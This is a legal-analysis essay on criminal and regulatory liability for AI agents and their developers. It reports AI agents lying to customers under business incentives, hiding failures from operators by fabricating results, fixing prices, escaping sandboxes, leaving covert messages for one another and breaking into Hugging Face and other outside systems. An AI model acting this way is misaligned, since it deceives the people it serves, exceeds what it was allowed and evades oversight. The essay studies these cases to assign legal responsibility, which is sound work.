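Some rules against deception don't depend on scienter. The hotel can often cancel its purchase if a false statement persuaded it to buy, even when the supplier made the statement innocently. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act also prohibits deceptive business practices. According to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, must show that a representation, omission or practice was material and likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It doesn't have to show that any particular consumer was deceived, or that the company meant to deceive anyone.

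If an American family had bought the chairs for its garden, the supplier could therefore have violated Section 5 even if no manager knew about the guarantee. This makes the deployer responsible for what its agent tells customers. But victims can't sue under Section 5. The FTC generally needs proof of knowledge or an earlier order against the company to obtain civil penalties, so the company's state of mind still affects how much it may have to pay.

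### The Rytr case

The FTC has also tried to use Section 5 against a developer. Rytr sold an AI writing service with more than 40 tools, one of which turned a few keywords into a detailed customer review. Subscribers paying $29 a month could generate unlimited text. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the reviews contained specific details unrelated to the user's input, so they would almost certainly be false if published. It accused Rytr of giving its customers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive the public. It also called the service an unfair practice because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews.

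The means-and-instrumentalities theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a clothing company labelled its products as wool when they weren't entirely wool. The shops that bought them knew the truth, so the company argued that it had deceived nobody. The Supreme Court held it responsible anyway because it had given the shops the means to deceive their customers.

Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the tool. The FTC defended the settlement by arguing that the tool was designed to produce thousands of realistic reviews from almost no input. The agency also cited 24 subscribers who had allegedly generated more than 10,000 reviews each, according to MediaPost's *FTC Finalizes Settlement With AI Company Rytr*, and an honest customer seems unlikely to need that many.

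Ferguson objected that the complaint didn't identify a single published review written with Rytr. The tool also had an obvious lawful use in helping real customers write a first draft. If a possible unlawful use were enough, he argued, the makers of pencils and printers would be liable too. He accepted that a company can be liable for a product with both lawful and unlawful uses, but only if the company knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to break the law. His example was *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), in which a clockmaker licensed its famous trademark, learned that the licensee was deceiving buyers with it, and did nothing.

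Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and in December 2025 the agency voted 2–0 to reopen the case and set the order aside. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC said the White House's AI Action Plan had directed it to review past orders that unduly burden AI innovation. It adopted Ferguson's reasoning and added that the complaint never alleged that Rytr knew, or should have known, that customers were using its reviews unlawfully. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, in *CFA Statement on the FTC's Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025), said the decision put "tech company profits over people".

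Ferguson's criticism of the complaint is persuasive because the FTC could have looked for published reviews and apparently found none to cite. But even after the reversal, a developer that has reason to know how a customer will use its product can still violate Section 5, whereas after *Cox* actual knowledge is not enough for contributory copyright infringement.

The defence that worked for Rytr would also be weaker for the developer of the supplier's agent. A Rytr customer had to copy and post the review, so a human decided whether to deceive anyone, whereas the sales agent invented the guarantee and sent it straight to the buyer. The FTC cleared Rytr partly because the company hadn't created deceptive marketing material itself, but a developer whose own servers generated the false promise can't claim that so easily. Nobody has tested this argument in court, and its success would probably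 depend on whether the developer had reason to expect such promises.

### Agents that lied without being told to

Several experiments suggest that developers have reason to expect agents to deceive. The most relevant is *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), which tested 18 models as customer service agents in eight fields, including airline refunds, security deposits and health insurance claims. In 64 of its 112 cases, a written rule entitled the customer to something the company would rather not give.

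A false statement can be an honest error, so the researchers first asked each model a neutral question, such as whether a customer was entitled to a refund. They counted lies only when the model had answered correctly. The model then dealt with a simulated customer for up to ten turns. In one version, its private instructions included a business reason to prefer the company's outcome but never mentioned lying. In another, its instructions were to deny the claim and give a false explanation. A second model, GPT-5.1, checked the conversations, and a lie counted only if GPT-5.1 quoted the exact false statement.

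On average, the models lied in about a quarter of cases when they had only the business incentive and in about 69% when told to lie. The rates varied widely between models, as these five show.

| Model | Lied with only a business incentive | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
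| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

In every field except debt collection, more than 80% of the lies involved an invented policy, such as a rule against refunds for opened packages. Among the 11 models that lied most under the incentive, simulated customers who began with little trust in the agent caught 72% of its lies, while those who began with a lot of trust caught 32%. Real customers may behave differently.

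The business incentive in this experiment was stronger than a sales target, because it directly favoured denying customers what they were owed. A deployer that wrote such instructions for a real agent would give a prosecutor evidence of its own intent. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School gave agents a more ordinary goal, as Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports. They had 20 models each run a simulated vending machine business for a year and maximise profits, without telling them either to break rules or to follow them. Some agents invented company policies to avoid refunds, and others fixed prices with their competitors. Because the agents had to pay for the computation they used, some began to dismiss refund requests without considering them.

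*Evolving Deception* (2026) found similar behaviour among agents competing for contracts. In a single round of bids, deception rates were above 84%, even when the agents' instructions didn't mention deception.

Agents also deceive the people they work for. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models tasks they couldn't complete as asked and found that the agents typically hid the failure, for example by guessing a result or fabricating a file. A manager who reads the sales agent's weekly report may therefore be as badly informed as one who doesn't, which makes the supplier's claim of ignorance more believable.

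### What can a developer still claim not to know?

Developers can no longer plausibly claim to be surprised that agents with commercial goals sometimes lie. Some of the evidence comes from their own staff. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Anthropic researchers and published on the company's research blog, describes frontier models assisting fraud, among other failures. American courts attribute employees' knowledge to their company, so Anthropic couldn't easily deny knowing about that risk.

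Fraud, however, concerns a particular statement, and the developer has never heard of the hotel. A known rate of lying is better evidence of recklessness, or of reason to know under Section 5, than of scienter about one guarantee. The hotel's lawyer might argue that if an agent has a million sales conversations a year and lies in 1% of them, its developer can be practically certain that thousands of customers will be deceived, and the *Model Penal Code* treats practical certainty about a result as knowledge. But courts seldom reason this way about products. Every large carmaker knows that people will die in its cars, and courts normally ask whether it took reasonable precautions, without treating it as having knowingly caused the deaths.

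A report about one model may also be a poor guide to the next. Andon Labs, which helped run the Harvard experiment, reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices but showed none of the deceptive behaviour the company had seen in three earlier Claude models. Its post on a later model, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, describes the agent telling a supplier about a cheaper rival quote that didn't exist. Claude Opus 5 then fabricated supplier bids and ignored refund complaints, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). A developer could fairly say that it couldn't have predicted a particular lie from Opus 4.8's results. But a developer that has built a model that rarely lies can't easily argue that lying is unavoidable, and it has reason to test every release after a later model has lied again.

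How a developer tests an agent also affects what it can claim about the agent's honesty. *DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 1,532 tasks in two versions, one neutral and one that added pressure, a reward, weak checks or conflicting goals. It measured whether the agents misreported their own work, for example by claiming to have downloaded a file that didn't exist. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of the neutral versions and more than 99% of the versions with an added factor. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from under 2% to 48%. A developer that tested only the neutral versions could truthfully report that its agent rarely deceived, then sell it to a company whose monthly targets create the kind of pressure those tests left out.

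Failing to run the harder test is probably not wilful blindness, because *Global-Tech* requires deliberate steps to avoid learning a fact. Cancelling the test after a worrying first result might be wilful blindness. A rule based on actual knowledge therefore favours developers that never look for failures, while researchers who publish their own models' failures give future plaintiffs evidence. The "reason to know" standard in the Rytr case reduces that advantage, because a developer that ignores others' published results can still be liable for what it would have learned from them.

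## Can a developer be guilty of a crime nobody told the agent to commit?

The FTC can pursue a developer that merely had reason to know how customers would use its product, but it can't send anyone to prison. Prosecutors seeking a prison sentence usually have to prove much more about what the developer knew or wanted. Their task is easiest when at least the user meant to commit a crime.

Suppose a fired bookkeeper tells an AI agent to break into her former employer's payroll system and copy everyone's salary, and the agent does it. She is guilty because she wanted the break-in and used the agent to do it. The company that built the agent helped her in the everyday sense, and it probably knows that some of its customers try things like this.

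### Helping a user who wants the crime

American law generally treats someone who helps a criminal as an accomplice only if they wanted the crime to succeed. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court explained why knowledge alone is not enough. After an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids and abets a terrorist attack. The companies allegedly knew that Islamic State had been recruiting and raising money on their platforms for years, and their algorithms had recommended its posts to users who seemed interested.

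All nine justices ruled for the companies. The claim was civil, but the Court drew on the criminal law of complicity and required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong. The companies had treated Islamic State like their billions of other users and had done nothing to help with this attack. If knowing about bad customers and failing to remove them were enough, a phone company would be an accomplice to the drug deals those customers arranged by phone.

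The developer of the bookkeeper's agent can use the same reasoning, although its position is somewhat worse because the agent performed the break-in, whereas the platforms only carried messages. Under *Taamneh*, more assistance can make up for less knowledge, and vice versa, and an agent that does nearly all the work provides a lot of assistance. But the developer would still have to know something about the bookkeeper's plan, and a company with millions of customers usually learns about such a plan afterwards, if at all.

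The Court also left open the possibility that suppliers of unusually dangerous goods could still be liable. It cited *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company kept selling morphine to a small-town doctor in quantities far beyond what his patients could need. The company was guilty of conspiracy because the size of the orders showed that the morphine was for illegal use. A developer that sold a hacking agent with its refusals removed to a customer with no security business would be in a similar position.

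English law is harsher on suppliers. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an "article", which includes a computer program, believing that it is likely to be used for hacking, even if the supplier doesn't want anyone hacked. Under their guidance, prosecutors should consider how widely people use the article for lawful purposes, so they are unlikely to charge the maker of a general-purpose agent and much more likely to charge the maker of the stripped-down hacking agent.

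### The Alien Chat convictions

In September 2025, a court in Shanghai's Xuhui district convicted Liu and Chen, two developers of the companion app Alien Chat, of producing obscene material for profit. The app itself had written the material in chats between users and AI characters, which were often about sex. It had more than 100,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom paid. The court sentenced Liu to four years in prison and Chen to eighteen months.

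Investigators sampled the conversations of 150 paying users and classed more than a quarter of the exchanges as obscene. The developers, Liu and Chen, hadn't written any of them. Their app ran on someone else's language model, but they had added standing instructions telling the model it could ignore legal and moral limits. The trial court treated those instructions as the decisive step in producing the obscene text. Liu and Chen said they had wanted livelier, more humanlike characters and that users had steered the conversations towards sex. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard their appeal in January 2026 and adjourned without a ruling.

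The prosecution could not have relied on complicity, because the users committed no crime by chatting in private and so the developers had nobody to be accomplices to. The court instead treated the developers as the principal offenders. This need not conflict with *Li v. Liu*, in which the Beijing Internet Court said that a model's designers had not decided the content of any one picture. The designers of an image generator are indifferent to what users draw with it, while the Alien Chat instructions removed the limits that kept a particular kind of content from paying customers. Alien Chat's developers, Liu and Chen, look more like Coscia, who specified his decoy orders in advance, than like the maker of a general-purpose agent.

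### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents did something that would have been a serious crime if a person had done it, and no human had asked them to. That spring, OpenAI had been training research models in sandboxes, isolated computers that restrict what a model can reach. Many of these sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first got onto the internet anyway on 26 May and also found ways to leave messages for one another. An internal team saw some of this happening in late May.

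On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out a piece of shared infrastructure. Security staff closed the weaknesses they knew about and rebuilt the system, but the managers in charge did not know about the message board or realise what it meant. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents were online again.

The test that led to the breach asked agents to exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for solutions elsewhere. On 11 and 12 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

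Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the alarm to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and announced the connection on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure the most they could do. In a later update, the company added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services.

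OpenAI therefore knew before the break-in that the agents were good at hacking and that it had reduced their safeguards. Somebody at the company also knew that agents had previously got onto the internet from places that should have prevented it. The company had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but didn't run it on this test. OpenAI has since found that the system's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

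Anthropic knew less. After OpenAI's announcement, it reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish report in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that two of the three hadn't noticed. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, which it blamed on a misconfiguration. Anthropic's later paper, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four break-ins and concludes that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

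Much less is publicly known about the June breach of Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI also said it had not intended. That agent was doing a health research task rather than a hacking test, so nobody had asked it to break into anything, even in a sandbox.

### What the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires

The main American hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of the federal criminal code. Each of its several offences requires a state of mind for particular elements of the offence. The table covers the five offences closest to the July break-ins. A "protected computer" includes almost any machine connected to the internet.

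| Clause | What the defendant must do | What must follow, and with what state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access | The defendant obtains information from a protected computer |
| (a)(4) | Knowingly, and with intent to defraud, access a protected computer without authorisation | The defendant furthers the fraud and obtains something of value |
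| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command | The defendant intentionally causes damage |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | The defendant recklessly causes damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation | Damage and loss result, whatever the defendant thought about them |

Cohen and colleagues think clause (a)(5)(B), which they describe as having a built-in recklessness standard, offers the best chance of a prosecution. They suggest that running a highly capable model on hacking tasks, with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside, could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk.

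That may well be reckless, but recklessness is enough only for the second half of the clause, the part about damage. The prosecutor also has to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation. So the clause covers a hacker who breaks into a hospital's computers to look around and recklessly crashes its records system, but not a company whose agents got in by accident, however reckless the company was about the damage.

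Comparing (a)(5)(B) with (a)(5)(C) confirms this reading. Both require that the access be intentional, but (B) also requires recklessness about the damage, while (C) requires no fault about it. When Congress strengthened the access requirement from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986, the Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish deliberate intrusions, not mistaken, inadvertent or careless ones.

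The other clauses don't avoid the problem. Clause (a)(5)(A) doesn't mention access, so a prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knowingly transmitted commands by running the agents, but would have to prove that the company intended damage. A fraud charge under (a)(4) would require proof that someone at the company planned to cheat somebody. The Hugging Face intrusion also may not have caused "damage" at all. The Act defines damage as impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system, and copying a file leaves the original in place. Taking over a server's administration is easier to describe as damage.

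Victims can also sue under Section 1030(g), which lets anyone who suffers damage or loss through a violation claim compensation, usually if the losses reach $5,000 within a year. Cohen and colleagues think this could support claims based on recklessness or foreseeability. But the victim still has to prove a violation, which requires showing intentional access, and the same subsection rules out claims for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face also seems unlikely to sue, since its chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI in OpenAI's own announcement for its collaboration.

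### Who accesses a website when an agent visits it?

As of 30 July, no court had ruled on criminal liability under the CFAA for an agent's autonomous hacking, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). Five days later, a federal appeals court decided a civil case about the meaning of "accesses", and the ruling affects both developers and users of agents.

Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and buy them. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the assistant, and then sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop accessing the accounts. It reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission and that the customers' permission was not enough.

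The Ninth Circuit set that order aside on 4 August. It held that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The result depended on how the assistant works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for the customer's computer to carry out. The court found that Perplexity never communicated directly with Amazon. This distinguished the case from *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable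 after it kept using Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. That company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

Because the CFAA is a criminal statute, judges resolve serious doubts about its meaning in the defendant's favour, a principle called the rule of lenity. The court also feared that Amazon's interpretation could turn ordinary customers into criminals for letting an agent do their shopping. That concern is sensible, but the ruling doesn't fully remove it, because if the customer is the one accessing Amazon, the customer is also the one doing so against Amazon's wishes. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks where this leaves users, and notes that the court expressly allowed Amazon to control access through its terms of service.

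Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says no court of appeals had faced the issue before. The judges ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win under these two statutes, on the evidence so far. Cooley reads the opinion as leaving open a different result for an agent that has greater autonomy or contacts a website more directly. So as agents choose more of their own steps, the developer may become the one who accesses the site.

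That matters to the health economist, whose agent probably ran on its developer's servers and contacted the statistics portal from there. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the developer can argue less convincingly than Perplexity could that the access was entirely the user's. The economist may only need to say that the request included neither the portal's unpublished files nor the route to them.

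The ruling would not help OpenAI in a case about Hugging Face. OpenAI built the agents, its staff set them the task, and they worked from its computers, with no customer in between. If agents are tools, these were OpenAI's, and a court could quite easily hold that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's systems. The dispute would then be about whether it did so intentionally.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, as Mealey's *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review Of Agentic AI Injunction* (2026) reported in August. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. The complaint alleges that server evidence contradicts a statement Perplexity made to the appeals court, and Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking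 law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, the main distinction between this case and *Power Ventures* will disappear.

### How far does the Morris worm help a prosecutor?

The closest precedent for a program that went out of control is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another). He wanted to show how poor security was on the early internet and designed the worm to use little computing time, but he misjudged how often it would copy itself. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that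 the instructions arrived too late.

At the time, the CFAA punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris said he had never meant to cause a loss, and argued that "intentionally" applied to the loss as well as the access. The Second Circuit held that it applied only to the access. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

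Cohen and colleagues cite *Morris* as guidance for the AI cases because the worm spread and caused damage without further direction from its creator. The decision helps a prosecutor in two ways. Morris hadn't chosen which computers the worm would infect, so a defendant needn't have heard of the victim. He also hadn't foreseen the scale of the harm, so a defendant can't escape liability by saying the program did far more damage than expected.

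*Morris* doesn't support holding OpenAI criminally liable for the access itself. Morris wrote the worm to get into computers on which he had no account, and it did so more often than he intended. OpenAI wanted its agents to break into software inside the sandbox, which it was entitled to do, and tried to stop them from reaching anything else. A better comparison would be a researcher who studied a worm on a laboratory network that was meant to be sealed, but left a cable connected to the outside. Nothing in *Morris* suggests that the researcher would be guilty, because the court convicted Morris on the basis that he had intended the access.

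Cohen and colleagues also rely on *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case in which a carmaker's remote software update allegedly caused unintended damage. The judge let the claim proceed. But Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars, so the case has the same limitation as *Morris*.

An agent that breaks out while doing exactly what its user wanted is much more like the Morris worm. If someone tells an agent to install itself on as many strangers' computers as possible without doing harm, and hospitals lose their records as a result, *Morris* supports convicting that person.

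### Is a foreseeable break-in an intended one?

To convict a developer for an agent's break-in, a prosecutor has to argue that it followed so predictably from the developer's choices that the developer must have intended it. Alston & Bird applies this reasoning to a user who gives a vague objective to an agent with known hacking abilities, and expects courts to ask whether the intrusion was foreseeable enough to make the user a knowing participant. The firm also says a company that deliberately avoids finding out how its agents achieve their goals may be treated as wilfully blind.

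The facts of the Hugging Face intrusion fit this argument unusually well. OpenAI selected agents for their persistence and skill, gave them tasks that no model had solved, made them less likely to refuse, and left them a limited outside connection for installing software. Some agents had already misused such a connection. Under the *Bank of New England* reasoning, a court could combine what the internal team saw in May with what the security staff learned in July, even though neither group knew all of it. OpenAI's explanation that the managers in charge hadn't learned how significant the warning signs were is close to the defence that failed in that case.

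Together, OpenAI's employees knew that agents had got onto the internet, but nobody knew that the agents would go on to break into another company, and most of what an agent can do on the internet is legal. What they knew falls short of the practical certainty that the *Model Penal Code* requires. English courts use a similar test of virtual certainty before they let a jury infer intention from foresight. A result can be foreseeable, and even likely, and still fall far short of that standard. Wilful blindness doesn't apply either, because it requires deliberately avoiding information, and OpenAI seems instead to have passed information between its teams badly.

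On the facts it has published, OpenAI was probably at most reckless, and perhaps only negligent if nobody who approved the tests had thought about a break-in. Anthropic has a stronger defense because it believed its tests were sealed, and someone who wrongly believes a system has no outside connection isn't consciously ignoring a risk. Alston & Bird reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that does something its developer couldn't reasonably have expected, but says that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change that.

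The argument for intent will be more convincing next time. If a laboratory ran the July test again in the same sandbox, with the same weaknesses, it could hardly say it expected the agents to stay inside. It also couldn't rely on having no particular victim in mind, because the defendant in *Morris* had none in mind either. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) makes the milder point that the next company will find it harder to claim ignorance because this incident received so much attention.

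Companies have some reason to worry about what they write down. Cohen and colleagues advise them to record each decision to reduce an agent's safeguards, along with the risks they considered and the containment they relied on, because a documented analysis can be a good defence to a charge of recklessness. This is true if the company followed its analysis. But the same document proves that someone was aware of the risk, which is usually the hardest element of recklessness for prosecutors to establish. If a company identifies a likely escape route in a memo and runs the test anyway, prosecutors can use the memo as evidence against it.

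### What a president can change

On 2 June 2026, five weeks before the intrusion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the identity fraud and wire fraud statutes against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". This specifically includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a crime or other unlawful purpose.

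The order can change which cases federal prosecutors prioritize. A complaint about an agent that would once have waited behind ransomware cases might now get an investigator. Prosecutors must still prove the same elements, because only Congress can amend the CFAA. The order's wording also assumes that the access was already illegal, so whether it applies still depends on intent. And "utilizes" and "employing" describe a person who uses AI to commit a crime, like the bookkeeper, more naturally than a company whose agents escaped.

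The order's Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), confirms these limits. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable against the United States or any other person, and agencies must carry it out consistently with existing law. Section 3 disclaims any mandatory licence for new models. Cohen and colleagues conclude that companies may now face exposure "that did not exist just a few months ago". Their conclusion is probably right about the chance of an investigation, but Alston & Bird describes the law more accurately in saying that the order doesn't expand the CFAA.

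### Britain has the same gap

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The intent doesn't have to concern any particular computer, so a developer couldn't defend itself by saying it had never thought about Hugging Face. But the developer must have intended to get into somebody's computer without permission, and Mishcon de Reya doubts that anyone at OpenAI did.

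Section 3 covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, and it carries up to ten years in prison. But a prosecutor must also prove that the defendant knew the act was unauthorised. Clause (a)(5)(B) of the CFAA likewise accepts recklessness only about the harm. Both legislatures were thinking of hackers, who know they are trespassing and often don't care what they damage.

Mishcon de Reya therefore identifies a possible gap in the legislation and asks when it should be a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm to other people's computers. Under British law, a developer that knowingly supplies a hacking agent to a suspicious customer can be guilty under section 3A even if it doesn't want a crime to be committed, yet a developer whose own agents break into a dozen companies may have committed no offence.

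### Australia and corporate culture

Australia's Criminal Code is the most interesting of the three for a prosecutor because it has its own rules for finding fault in a company. The Medicare incident would most naturally fall under section 478.1, which requires that the defendant cause unauthorised access to restricted data, intend to cause the access, and know that it is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years.

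The first requirement, causing access, is fairly easy to establish against whoever ran the agent. Under the Code, a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it, and starting an agent that then fetches the data surely does. It may be harder to show that the data was restricted. Data counts as restricted only if an access control system protects it, and the agent may have used an address that needed no login. If so, there may have been no offence, whatever anyone intended.

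Even if a control did exist, an individual user who had asked for health statistics would lack both the intention and the knowledge. But under section 12.3, a court attributes intention, knowledge or recklessness to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the offence. Prosecutors can prove this authorisation or permission through the board or a senior manager. They can also show that the company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance.

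This goes further than *Bank of New England*, where at least one employee had known each fact attributed to the bank. An Australian court could, in principle, attribute an intention to a company when no individual had it. The evidence would be the company's practices, such as whether staff had to report agents they saw evading controls and whether anyone could stop a test. OpenAI has said that weaknesses in how it escalated early warning signs contributed to the Hugging Face incident. An American prosecutor could use that admission to argue recklessness, while an Australian prosecutor in a case with similar facts could try to use such an admission to prove intent.

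There are good reasons to doubt that it would work. The culture has to lead to a breach of the particular provision, so slack supervision in general isn't enough. A company that punished its models during training for hacking outsiders would have evidence of the opposite culture. The Code is also written for acts committed by humans. It attributes to a company the conduct of an "employee, agent or officer", and software is not an agent in the legal sense, so the prosecution would have to build its case on the conduct of the engineers who started the agent. Courts also consider whether the person who committed the offence reasonably believed that a senior manager would have authorised it, a test that fits an AI model poorly.

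Australian prosecutors have rarely used the corporate culture provisions, even against companies whose human employees broke the law. The government has since proposed a new offence.

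## How does driving law move responsibility to the developer?

To convict a company over an escaped agent, a prosecutor usually has to show intention or knowledge among its staff. The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* largely removes that problem for self-driving cars. The person in the driver's seat is not liable for how an authorised car drives itself, and a company answers to a regulator instead. No other field has a clearer statutory shift from user to developer, although most of the Act is not yet in force.

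### Two crashes, two human defendants

Without such a statute, prosecutors tend to charge whoever had the job of watching the road. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Crash investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

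One county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Another charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, because her phone had been streaming a television show. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In December 2019, Kevin Riad's Tesla left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot engaged, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and killed two people in another car. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay alert. Prosecutors charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter and did not charge Tesla. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation.

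Neither prosecutor had to prove that the defendant wanted to hurt anyone. A driver who stops watching the road is relatively easy to convict of an offence based on carelessness or recklessness. It is much harder to show that particular engineers were criminally negligent in design decisions they made months earlier.

### Authorising a car to drive itself

Under the British scheme, the transport secretary first decides whether a vehicle passes a "self-driving test". Its makers must have designed it to travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally in specified places and conditions. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or the road in order to intervene immediately.

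That definition would have excluded the cars Vasquez and Riad were in, because both had to monitor the road. Under the Act, the person supervising such a car remains liable as its driver. Liability shifts when the government accepts that a human no longer has to watch, rather than gradually as autonomy increases.

The draft safety principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) set the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of an average driver. They describe such a driver as one who, among other things, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules and adapts to road conditions. Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a higher standard, but the government replied that nobody had defined one it could measure. The government also considers it unrealistic to expect no collisions.

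Each authorisation specifies how to switch a self-driving feature on and off, where it may operate, and whether it needs a **user-in-charge**, someone in the car who is in a position to take control but isn't controlling it. A taxi with nobody in the front seat has no user-in-charge, so a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. In those cases, the Act divides responsibility between a developer and a deployer, though one company could be both.

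It is a crime to use a car with nobody able to control it and without the required authorisation and oversight. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Users have a defence if they prove that they didn't know the relevant facts and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know them.

### What the user-in-charge still answers for

Suppose a commuter switches on an authorised self-driving feature on the motorway and reads a novel. If the car speeds or follows the one in front too closely, she commits no offence, provided she can prove that she was the user-in-charge. The immunity can also cover a crash just after she takes the wheel, if the car caused the situation and she drove carefully and competently.

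The immunity normally ends if the car issues a "transition demand", a warning to take control, and she lets the time allowed run out. The car must give her enough time to prepare, and it must keep driving safely while she does. It must also deal safely with her failure to respond. If it doesn't, and an offence results, she keeps her immunity.

For all other purposes, the law still treats her as the driver. She has to be sober and hold a licence, because her condition and qualifications are not part of how the car drives. She is responsible for unpaid tolls and for where she leaves the car. She loses her immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

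Parliament also created a new offence for users-in-charge. The commuter is guilty if she uses the car in a dangerous state that would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when she switched the feature on. She might commit the offence by using the car with a badly damaged sensor, even if she hadn't noticed the damage. So her immunity for the car's driving comes with a duty to notice when the car is obviously unsafe to use.

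### Who answers for the driving?

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will probably be the carmaker or the company that developed the software. A public register identifies it. The entity must be reputable, financially sound and competent, and it has general responsibility for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test.

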